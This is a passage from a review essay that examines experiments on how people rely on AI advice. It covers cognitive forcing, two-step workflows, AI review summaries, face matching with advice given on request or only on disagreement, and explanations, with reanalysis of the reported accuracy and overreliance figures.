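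The response to forcing also depended on difficulty. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, explains that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. If this pattern holds elsewhere, forcing helps least on difficult cases, where people most need help. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, this time from AI explanations in general.

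### From online participants to professionals

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single task with little at stake, but they expect the results to apply broadly because experts also rely on mental shortcuts. This reliance on shortcuts is a reason to expect professionals to have the same problem, but it is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work, since the remedy depends on what people can do when they stop to think.

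The simulated AI's mistakes were unusually easy to check, because it always overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph and that about half of people could identify without help. A radiologist may look at a faint shadow for much longer without learning whether the AI was right to flag it. But professionals know far more about their cases than online workers know about carbohydrate, so their first decisions should be more worth protecting from the AI's influence. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

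The AI in the meal experiment was also wrong far more often than many professional tools are. If an AI were right 95% of the time, the rates implied by the experiment suggest that people would find the main source of carbohydrate about 4 percentage points less often with forcing than with the ordinary displays. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, which they might not. Still, a hospital that adopts forcing because it reduced overreliance in this experiment could easily lose more when people reject good advice than it gains when they reject bad advice.

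Some professionals already reject too much advice, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have done. Green and Chen cite research on judges in Kentucky and Virginia, who often overrode a risk model's recommendations for release and relied on the model less over time. Judges may have good reasons that a risk estimate doesn't account for. But in a workplace where people dismiss the AI too often, strengthening their attachment to a first decision could make the problem worse.

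Participants in the meal experiment earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, so most had little reason to check an explanation unless the design made them. A physician who is responsible for a patient has a better reason, but also has other patients waiting. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, one commentator suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems. De Jong is less confident. Experts who can already evaluate advice critically may find it tedious when a system withholds it, and employers who reward speed may not accept the delay. People may also learn to click through a forcing step without thinking, as they do with repeated computer warnings, and an experiment in which each person uses a design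 for only 13 meals can't detect that.

For diagnosis, Yin and colleagues' experiment with physicians is better evidence for asking people to decide first than the meal experiment is. The meal experiment is more useful for showing how a design can reduce overreliance without changing overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. That would avoid most of the harm forcing does when the AI is right, provided the system can predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

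## Student records and product reviews: recent tests of order with lay users

The meal experiment pooled three forcing designs, so its results show little about the effect of deciding first on its own. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared a two-step workflow directly with a one-step workflow and got the opposite result. People who recorded a decision before seeing the AI's verdict followed its wrong verdicts more often than people who saw the verdict from the start.

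### Fifteen students and four wrong verdicts

The 298 online participants each read 15 records of university students in Portugal and predicted who would drop out, supposedly so that those students could get extra help. Each record listed grades and credits from the first two semesters, family background, and information about tuition and debt. The one-step workflow had 152 participants and the two-step workflow had 146. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which used green or red shading to mark the items that had supposedly influenced the AI's prediction.

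In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) simulated the AI because even simple models predicted more than 95% of the outcomes correctly, which would have left very few mistakes to study. They fixed the verdicts in advance, 11 right and four wrong, and then worked out which items in each record fitted the verdict.

Two-step participants got 67% of their first choices right. Final accuracy across both workflows was 73%, the same as the AI's, so people and AI together did not outperform the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with a first choice, people switched 35% of the time. They seem to have had some skill in choosing when to switch, because the AI was only about 6 points more accurate than their first choices, and switching at random at that rate would have gained them only about 2 points. The 2025 paper shows this skill more directly in a larger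 set of two-step data, where people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong.

The two-step workflow nevertheless increased overreliance. The odds of agreeing with a wrong verdict were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step workflow (log-odds coefficient = 0.46, p = .001).

The other results allow a rough conversion into percentages. Participants agreed with the AI on 73.3% of records and were right on about 73%. These two rates can differ only on records where the AI's verdict was wrong, because agreeing with a correct verdict also means being right. Since the rates were nearly equal, participants must have agreed with about half of the wrong verdicts. Around that average, odds 1.6 times as high correspond to agreement of about 44% in the one-step workflow and 56% in the two-step workflow. Only four of the 15 verdicts were wrong, so that gap would lower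 two-step participants' overall accuracy by about 3 points. They may have made up a little of this on the other 11 records, since their overall agreement with the AI was also slightly higher (p = .06).

### Mistakes that people made before the advice

Spillner and colleagues counted any agreement with a wrong verdict as overreliance, which includes people who had already made the same mistake alone. If people misjudged these four records as often as the others, about 33% of their first choices on them were wrong before they saw the AI's verdict. If 34% of the people who were right at first then switched to the wrong verdict, as in the 2025 data, total agreement would be 56%, which happens to match the estimate above. On these assumptions, more than half of the measured overreliance in the two-step workflow was mistakes people had already made on their own.

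This makes the level of overreliance misleading, but it doesn't explain the difference between the workflows. Both groups judged the same records, and people in the one-step workflow would have made mistakes of their own.

The objection matters more for the interpretation. Spillner and colleagues suggest that spending time on a first choice made people more open to the AI's suggestion, and so more easily misled. But the two-step workflow could also have raised agreement by making people less likely to correct their own mistakes. Someone who has chosen "drop out" and then sees the AI choose it too may take this as confirmation. In the 2025 data, people almost never changed a choice when the AI agreed with it. The researchers could separate these explanations by reporting how many first choices on the four records were wrong. That figure would also give an unaided baseline for the one-step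 group.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on only four student records. The 298 participants made nearly 1,200 decisions, which is plenty for estimating how people judged these four students but much weaker evidence of how they would judge others. The statistical model allowed some records to be harder than others, but it assumed that the order of the steps had the same effect on all of them. If one record happened to mislead people mainly on a second look, it could have produced much of the difference, and the p-value would not reflect this.

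The paper's abstract reports no evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance. Its conclusion section makes the stronger claim that the two-step workflow increases overreliance. The more cautious finding is still useful to designers, because the two-step workflow took participants an average of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8 for the one-step workflow.

### A few seconds for each explanation

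Cognitive forcing is meant to make people examine the AI's reasons. The 2025 paper suggests that having people decide first often doesn't achieve this. It covers 283 people, all of whom used the two-step workflow. They probably include the 146 from the later paper, since the group sizes match. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the shading, a bar chart, or a text that ChatGPT had written from the same information.

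In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's output before making their final choice. In the second round of data collection, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the answer that contradicted both the record and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

This doesn't show that participants were careless. They had little reason to read on, because the instruction appeared on the easiest record, where everyone had chosen correctly and the AI agreed. The text explanations were also long. One that the paper reproduces has more than 250 words, takes about a minute to read, and includes speculation that low unemployment might have helped the student find a part-time job. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than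 20 seconds, probably because people hesitate over harder records.

People were more attentive when the AI contradicted them. When it agreed with their first choice, they spent only about half as long on the second. A two-step workflow may therefore direct attention to disagreements, where advice can help, but leave mistakes that the person and the AI both make unexamined.

Spending more time with an explanation didn't necessarily make people better at judging it. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched to the AI's verdict 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For participants with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the two groups differed in their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

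People also showed some sign of attachment to their first choice. The longer they had spent on it, the less likely they were to switch. This fits the prediction that commitment makes people stubborn, and fits poorly with the idea that time spent on a first choice makes them more open to the AI. But nobody assigned people to think for longer, so those who did may have had better reasons for their answers.

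### Explanations changed stated trust but not reliance

After the 15 records, participants in the 2026 study answered a questionnaire about their trust in the AI. The effect of explanations on their answers depended on the workflow:

| Average stated trust (1 to 5) | One-step workflow | Two-step workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations lowered stated trust by 0.16 points in the one-step workflow and raised it by 0.14 points in the two-step workflow. Neither change was large, but the interaction between order and explanation was statistically significant (p < .01). Spillner and colleagues suggest that this interaction might help explain why earlier experiments disagree about whether explanations increase trust, since some used one workflow and some used the other.

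This may be because people read an explanation differently once they have an opinion. A participant who sees good grades shaded green after choosing "graduate" finds their own reasoning confirmed, while one who sees the shading from the start has no reasoning of their own to compare it with. The results for knowledge fit this idea. People who felt they knew enough about the subject trusted the AI more in the two-step workflow, while people who felt they knew little trusted it more in the one-step workflow. But all the factors in the analysis, including workflow, explanations and knowledge, together accounted for only 8% of the variation in trust.

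None of this carried over to behaviour. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong, and the effect of the two-step workflow on this did not depend on whether people saw an explanation. People who felt they knew little also reported less trust in the AI, but they relied on it as much as everyone else.

Across all participants, the correlation between stated trust and agreement with the AI was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35), so trust accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Trust's correlation with the switch rate was also 0.25. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation more broadly and likewise found that people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more.

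Part of the gap comes from the agreement rate, because someone who judges students much as the AI does will often agree with it even without trusting it. The switch rate avoids this problem, but it was also weakly related to trust. A designer who used the questionnaire to choose a workflow would have picked the two-step workflow with explanations, which had the highest trust score, even though the two-step workflow also had higher overreliance.

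### What a first decision involves

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance with forcing designs, although the AI was wrong about as often as in the student records study (25% of meals, compared with 27% of records). The two results may not conflict, because the pooled designs are weak evidence about the effect of deciding first. If they do conflict, several differences in design could explain why.

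Participants chose from about ten ingredients in the meal experiment but from only two outcomes for students. With ten options, a person who errs alone will often choose something other than the AI's wrong answer, so matching that answer is better evidence of following the AI. Having only two options makes the measure less precise, but this would be more likely to hide a benefit of deciding first than to reverse it.

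A more promising explanation is how easily people could see the AI's mistakes. They could spot mistakes in the meal photographs, but they had no visible way to tell that a prediction about a student was wrong. Some students with good grades do drop out, and when the AI disagrees with a person's prediction, the person learns only that the AI predicted something else. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated explanations couldn't reveal a recurring weakness in the AI either.

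The incentives also differed. The meal experiment offered a bonus, while the researchers in the student experiment suggest that future studies add performance incentives. This difference probably can't explain the direction of the result. Spillner and colleagues point out that uninterested participants would be likely to accept the verdict in the one-step workflow and keep their first choice in the two-step workflow, which would have made deciding first look better than it was.

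The amount of work people put into their first decision may also matter. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers responded to classroom scenarios. Those who judged first were less likely to reproduce a misleading recommendation, both in their final teaching plan and in their reasons for it. Judging first helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong, and it seems to have done little harm when the recommendation was right. These trainees had to commit to a plan and a rationale before they saw the AI's, which gave them something specific to compare it with, whereas participants in the student experiment only had to pick one of two outcomes. Yin and colleagues' physicians, who also benefited from late advice, had likewise put more work into the case first.

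*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments that offer only indirect support for deciding first. When the AI was wrong, people who had not yet seen its assessment judged more accurately than people who had. This shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that making an earlier judgment protects the final one. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment before judging appeared to help in the first experiment, but the second, larger experiment found no statistically significant benefit.

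In the student experiment, participants got no feedback after each record on whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes the design of a laboratory experiment on repeated forecasts that varies both the order of advice and whether people receive warnings about its accuracy, but no results have been reported yet.

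### An AI summary before or after the reviews

Everyone in the student experiment saw the same record, and the researchers varied whether people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead varied whether people read an AI's summary before or after the material it summarises. Amazon, for example, places a summary beginning "Customers say" above its customer reviews. In the terms used for other tools, the reviews are evidence and the summary is the AI's interpretation.

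The 278 American participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw the seller's description. In half of the conditions, they then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and in the other half they saw the reviews first. Each participant saw the same order for all four products. After each of the three stages, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

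The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries by hand into positive and negative versions, so that "easy to use" in one became "difficult to use" in the other. They also chose either four favourable or four unfavourable real reviews. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination, including two in which the summary contradicted the reviews.

Summaries moved people's attitudes towards a product by an average of 0.64 points in the direction of the summary. The order made a large difference. These estimates, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' model, are for a person whose previous rating was average:

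| Shift in attitude towards the summary | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

A summary had roughly twice as much influence when it came first. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones in either position, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, leaving little room to improve it. People's likelihood of buying followed a similar pattern.

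Reviews moved ratings by about the same amount whether they came first or second, so Wang and colleagues' interpretation that people anchor on whichever source comes first fits only the summaries. Their main test of order also combined the two sources. If people had simply favoured the first source, the summary's advantage in one order would have cancelled the reviews' advantage in the other, and the test would have shown no effect.

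A simpler explanation is that people who have just read the reviews learn little from a summary, whereas those who have read only a summary can still get details and personal experience from the reviews. When the two sources agreed, 55% of attitude ratings did not change after the summary, compared with 43% after the reviews.

Participants in both groups had rated the product at least once before they saw the summary, so having recorded an opinion can't explain the effect of order here. The groups differed in how much they had read. This fits the suggestion that people resist advice better when they have reasons of their own, and it may be why making a quick prediction about a student did so little to help people resist advice.

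### Reviews that overturned a first impression

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews usually influenced attitudes more. Averaged over the two orders, the model's estimates imply that conflicting reviews moved attitudes about 1.4 points in their own direction and conflicting summaries about 0.7. Reading four reviews was therefore enough, on average, to undo the impression left by an earlier summary. The averages don't show whether this held equally for positive and negative summaries. A negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came first, and favourable reviews may not have fully reversed this.

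Participants who sided with the reviews didn't necessarily judge better. A real summary draws on many more reviews than the four they read, so a shopper might reasonably give it more weight. The researchers had invented one side of the summary and selected one side of the reviews, and there was no correct rating. The results can therefore show which source influenced people, but not whether either order helped them choose better products. Real summaries also tend to be more balanced than the rewritten ones, and might create weaker first impressions.

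As in the student experiment, participants' reports differed from their behavior. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That is a fair reading, but "helpful" and "influential" aren't the same. A shopper may change their mind after reading a summary and still find the reviews more helpful, because the reviews explain what was wrong with the camera.

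Placement seems to matter less on a page where people can read in any order. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, with an AI summary at the top of the page, one in the middle, or none. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those at the top moved attitudes 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations further than those in the middle, but placement did not measurably affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

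Early summaries are also more of a concern on ordinary pages than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because shoppers can stop reading after the summary and never see the reviews that could correct a misleading one. The experiment showed the reviews to every participant, including those who already had a summary. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

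## Face matching: AI advice on request or only on disagreement

In most of the two-step workflows described so far, people made a first decision and then saw the AI's verdict, whether or not they wanted it. A tool can instead show the verdict only on request, or only when the person disagrees with it, as the alerts in German breast screening did. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas in three preregistered experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. None of the selective designs measurably changed overall accuracy compared with showing the advice alongside the faces.

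### The faces and the three designs

The participants were members of the public in Germany, recruited online. They saw pairs of cropped greyscale photographs of men, and half of the pairs showed the same man twice. The advice came from Facenet, an openly available face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Its mistakes were real, unlike the simulated ones in the meal and student records experiments. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they never learned whether their answers were correct. The best-performing tenth earned a bonus.

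People, including professionals, commonly get 10% to 20% of such pairs wrong even in good conditions, according to a companion paper, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). The AI was therefore better than a typical participant, but by a small enough margin that people could still contribute.

Each participant used every design in their experiment, with different face pairs for each. The researchers rotated the pairs so that each one appeared with every design.

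| | Verdict on request | Similarity score on request | Verdict only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 77 | 86 |
| Shown at first | Faces | Faces and verdict | Faces |
| Compared with | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict and score shown with the faces | Verdict shown with the faces, and no AI |
| How often the extra information appeared | 27% of pairs | 13% of pairs | 15% of pairs |
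| Overall accuracy, compared with showing everything at once | No measurable difference | No measurable difference | No measurable difference |
| Agreement with the AI when the extra information appeared | Higher | Lower | Lower when the AI was right |
| Confidence | Not measured | Not measured | Measured after each disagreement |

### Asking for a verdict

The odds of a correct answer were 0.93 times as high when participants had to request the AI's verdict as when they saw it by default (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.05). The researchers' statistical model implies that, for a typical participant and face pair, accuracy was slightly lower on request when the AI was right (94.9% versus 95.6% by default) but higher when the AI was wrong (about 77% versus 70%). The second gap is about ten times as large, but the AI was wrong on only 7.5% of pairs, so the two effects nearly cancel.

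Kokje and colleagues then analysed the pairs on which people had asked for the verdict separately from those on which they had not. When people had asked, they followed the AI more than with the default display, mainly when it was right. When they had not asked, they made more mistakes than with the default display on pairs the AI got right, and fewer on pairs it got wrong.

This doesn't show that asking makes people more receptive, because people chose when to ask. They probably ask when they are unsure, and someone without a firm view has little reason to reject an answer. Suppose a person is sure about 75 of 100 pairs and unsure about 25. They always accept the AI's verdict when unsure, and they contradict it on five of the pairs they are sure about. If they see every verdict by default, they agree with 95% of them. If they see verdicts only on request and ask only when unsure, they see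 25 and agree with all of them, even though their response to the AI hasn't changed. The statistical model accounted for differences in pairs' difficulty and people's accuracy, but not for which pairs a particular person found hard.

The main weakness of giving advice only on request is that people who are confidently wrong don't ask for it. It also protects people from bad advice only if they often decide without asking, as they did with faces but may not do in other tasks. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because the AI's advice on them was nearly always wrong. When people could request this advice, they did so on 5.3 of the six questions on average, or 4.5 when they earned ten cents for a right answer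 and lost ten for a wrong one.

When no money was at stake, letting people ask the AI for advice cut "I don't know" answers from 32% to 2%. In a separate experiment that showed the advice automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%. Only 11% of answers were correct with advice on request and 7% with automatic advice, compared with 28% for people in the first experiment who had no AI. Having to request the advice therefore offered little protection. Someone who has forgotten a film can't check the AI's answer or find their own, whereas in face matching the faces stay on the screen.

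### Asking for a similarity score

In the second experiment, people always saw the verdict and could ask for a similarity score. Facenet calculates how alike two faces are and classifies them as a match if the score is above 60%. A score of 62% therefore indicates a close call, much as a low confidence figure would. The score doesn't show which features led to the verdict, so it explains very little.

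People asked for the score on 12% of the pairs the AI got right and 20% of those it got wrong. After asking, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared by default, and they were less accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their average accuracy was highest after asking, but the difference could be due to chance.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. If so, the button mainly reveals who is sceptical, and the score need not have caused the scepticism. The doubts had some basis, since people asked more often when the AI was wrong. But right verdicts were so much more common that the AI was still right on about 88% of the pairs for which people asked:

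0.925 × 0.120 ÷ (0.925 × 0.120 + 0.075 × 0.199) = 0.88

A person can thus be right to be more suspicious than usual and still lose accuracy by acting on the suspicion.

The researchers conclude that the scores were harmful. Their evidence is too weak for that claim, because it compares people in two different experiments and relies partly on pairs that participants had selected by asking for advice. In the companion paper, 75 people used the same AI both with scores shown by default and without scores. The scores raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but helped only on pairs that the AI judged correctly.

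### Showing the verdict only on disagreement

In the third experiment, people made a first decision alone. They moved on to the next pair if their decision matched the AI's verdict; otherwise, they saw the verdict and decided again. They knew how this worked, and the instructions warned that disagreeing with the AI didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

Both designs with AI improved on having no AI, and they did not differ measurably from each other. Accuracy was 93.2% with disagreement-only advice, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. The paper's percentages make it possible to reconstruct what happened at each step:

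| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with disagreement-only advice | 3,182 | 258 |
| First decision correct | 89.4% | 74.4% |
| Disagreements, after which the verdict appeared | 338 | 192 |
| Person switched to the AI's verdict | 200 (59%) | 31 (16%) |
| Final accuracy, disagreement-only advice | 95.7% | 62.4% |
| Final accuracy, verdict shown with the faces | 94.0% | 71.7% |

People were much better at choosing when to switch than in the earlier experiments with lay participants. They switched to correct verdicts 43 percentage points more often than to wrong ones, compared with 8 points for the hotel reviews with highlighting and 14 for the student records. This may be easier with faces because looking again can show which verdict is correct.

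The accuracy identity, T = a·c + (1 − a)·w, gives the overall results:

- disagreement-only advice: 0.925 × 0.957 + 0.075 × 0.624 = 93.2%
- verdict shown with the faces: 0.925 × 0.940 + 0.075 × 0.717 = 92.3%

Disagreement-only advice led to more accurate decisions when the AI was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant. If they hold for other faces, this design is more accurate overall whenever the AI is right more than about 85% of the time. However, the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each design (nine different pairs in all), so the estimates for wrong verdicts could easily change with other faces.

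The identity also shows how much accuracy people can lose by rejecting the verdicts of an AI this accurate. If a design led people to reject 10 more of every 100 wrong verdicts, overall accuracy would rise by 0.75 points. If it also led them to reject just one more of every 100 right verdicts, accuracy would fall by 0.93 points, more than cancelling the gain. In the experiment, people rejected the AI's verdict in 138 of the 338 disagreements in which it was right, which lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. Accepting wrong verdicts lowered it by only 0.9 points. People lost another 1.9 points on pairs where they made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted a second look.

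But when the AI's verdict appears only on disagreement, people don't see most of its correct verdicts, because they have already given the same answer. Although the AI was right 92.5% of the time overall, only 64% of the 530 verdicts that people saw were right. Someone who accepted all of them would have scored 92.5%, and someone who ignored them all would have scored 88.3%. Participants did slightly better than either, so some scepticism was justified.

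### Did disagreement-only advice reduce overreliance?

Kokje and colleagues report that people accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions with disagreement-only advice and 2.1% with the default display. They conclude that delayed, selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. For disagreement-only advice, the final decisions suggest almost the opposite.

The 2.1% overreliance figure includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. The 0.9% figure excludes them because they never saw the verdict, and including them raises it to 2.8%. Judging by people's first decisions, the default display lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the pairs where the AI was wrong, and disagreement-only advice lowered it by 12 points.

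Underreliance was lower with disagreement-only advice (4.0% of all decisions) than with the default display (5.6%), even though people rejected 41% of the correct verdicts they saw after a disagreement and only 6% of those in the default display. The correct verdicts shown after a disagreement all went to people who had just judged the pair wrongly, while most of those in the default display accompanied pairs that people would have judged correctly anyway. Measured against first decisions, the default display corrected about 43% of the mistakes people would otherwise have made when the AI was right, and disagreement-only advice corrected 59%.

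Disagreement-only advice therefore seems to have influenced people more, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. A verdict is harder to ignore when it appears only after a disagreement and requires a new answer than when it appears beside every pair. The researchers suggest delayed advice for high-risk settings such as passport control, where they would prefer people to be sceptical. These figures don't support using disagreement-only advice for that purpose, since more of the AI's mistakes remained in people's final answers with it.

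The confidence ratings are the best evidence of scepticism. After a disagreement with the AI, people rated their confidence in their second decision from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected a wrong verdict than when they made either kind of mistake, but accepting a right verdict left them no more confident than making a mistake. This may reflect the difficulty of the faces as much as people's view of the AI, because people who keep a correct answer are often looking at an easy pair, while people who switch have just discovered that the pair is hard. Nobody rated their confidence with the default display, so the experiment can't show whether the order of events made people more sceptical.

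### Estimating who is likelier to be right

Advice on request depends on people knowing when they need help. Disagreement-only advice avoids that problem but requires people to make a first decision on every case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried a third approach, in which the system estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on each case and uses that estimate to choose the workflow. They did not rely on people's own confidence because, in a small preliminary study, it was unrelated to their accuracy.

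The task was to predict from five facts, such as age, occupation and years of education, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 people alone. The system turned these answers into a set of if-then rules that approximated the participant's reasoning, and the participant could correct the rules. For each new case, the system found the 10 most similar past cases with known incomes and checked how often the participant's rules would have given the right answer. It calculated the participant's likelihood of being right as:

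likelihood = average over the 10 cases of [weight × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − weight) × 0.5]

The weight is 2 ÷ (2 + distance), where distance measures how much the past case differs from the new one. Very different cases therefore move the estimate little from 50%. If all 10 cases were at a distance of 2 and the rules were right on eight, the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. The system compared this estimate with the AI's confidence, which it could treat as the AI's chance of being right because confidence closely matched accuracy in this task.

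In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated at 0.48 with people's actual accuracy. When only the person or the AI was right, the method correctly identified which one 76% of the time. A simpler rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% did so 67% of the time.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, who judged another 20 people using one of five designs:

| Design | What participants saw | Accuracy |
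|---|---|---|
| Human only | No AI | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's verdict and confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The verdict and both estimated likelihoods | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | The verdict at once if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise after a first decision | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation every time, but the verdict only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

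The AI alone was right on 70% of the cases, so on average all three designs that used the estimates achieved complementarity. Only the adaptive workflow was significantly more accurate than the AI confidence design (p = .027), with about one more correct answer in every 20 cases. The gain came from people agreeing less often with the AI's wrong verdicts, while their agreement with its correct verdicts did not measurably change.

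It is less clear that the estimates caused this gain. Ma and colleagues had no group that always decided first, and none in which the order varied at random. Deciding first on some cases might have helped even if the system had chosen those cases badly. In the adaptive workflow group, 53% said they thought harder when they had to answer first, and 46% said the order made little difference.

The AI was also about as accurate as the participants, so each might be the better judge in many cases. With an AI as accurate as the one in the face-matching experiments, the estimates would probably favour the AI in most cases, and the adaptive workflow would mostly work like an ordinary one-step workflow. The method would be hard to apply to faces anyway, because few people could write down rules for recognising them. It also requires each user to judge a batch of cases alone before the system can help,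 and assumes that their reasoning stays the same afterwards.

Other studies have used different information to decide when to show advice. The system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) waits for a person's first estimate of a defendant's risk, then shows the algorithm's estimate only if it predicts that the algorithm's will be more accurate. Its decision to advise or not was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for advising at random and 42% for always advising. These figures measure the timing of the advice, not the quality of people's final decisions. An exploratory analysis in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) suggests adapting to the person as well as the case. People who tended to overrely on the AI were more accurate on hard questions when they saw its answer after giving their own. Other people were usually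 faster, and about as accurate, when they saw it first.

### When the AI gives no verdict

Designs that withhold some verdicts may also change how people behave. In the adaptive recommendation group, Ma and colleagues noticed that people seemed to get used to working without the AI and then used its verdicts less when they did appear. In a clinical experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding potentially harmful predictions partly offset the damage that an inaccurate AI did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction missed significantly more patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

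How people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice may depend on how knowledgeable they think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality the same, so better advice can't explain the results. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they received, apparently because weighing every recommendation against their own view was tiring, while people who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

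## Sentiment, exam questions and mazes: adding an explanation to the AI's answer

The face-matching experiments varied when people saw the AI's verdict. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead tested the effect of adding the AI's reasons, using three tasks. Showing people explanations as well as the AI's verdict and confidence did not measurably improve their accuracy, and on two of the tasks it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Later researchers have argued that the result depends on whether an explanation makes the answer easier to check.

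### An AI about as accurate as the people

Explanations often raised accuracy in earlier experiments, but the AI in those experiments was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. When the AI is that much better, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, so Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

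Participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or mostly negative, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. In pilot tests, people working without the AI were right on 85% to 87% of the reviews and 67% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 people, working on 50 reviews or 20 questions. They saw the AI's output with each item, decided once, and then learned whether they were right. For the reviews, the largest bonuses required higher accuracy than the AI's, so nobody could earn them by copying it.

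Everyone who had the AI's help saw its verdict and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the verdict or a convincing phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. No software at the time could write usable explanations for the exam questions, so the researchers condensed the explanations in a preparation book and wrote similar arguments for the wrong options. Some explanations supported only the AI's verdict. Others also argued for its second choice, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low.

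### More agreement, right or wrong

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting that supported the verdict. On the other two tasks, too, people with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But no type of explanation, including those the researchers wrote themselves, made people significantly more accurate than showing them just the verdict and confidence.

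These totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explanations that supported the verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, these explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of those mistakes were on reviews that people easily judged correctly on their own. Participants could see the AI fail on obvious cases, and 30% of those sampled said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for exam questions.

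Explanations had little room to help in this comparison, because low confidence already flagged most of the AI's mistakes. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of the eight were in the half where it was less confident. Someone who looked only at the confidence figure could learn that the AI was wrong on 28% of the less confident half and 4% of the rest. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much explanations add to a good confidence figure than of how much they add to the AI's answer alone.

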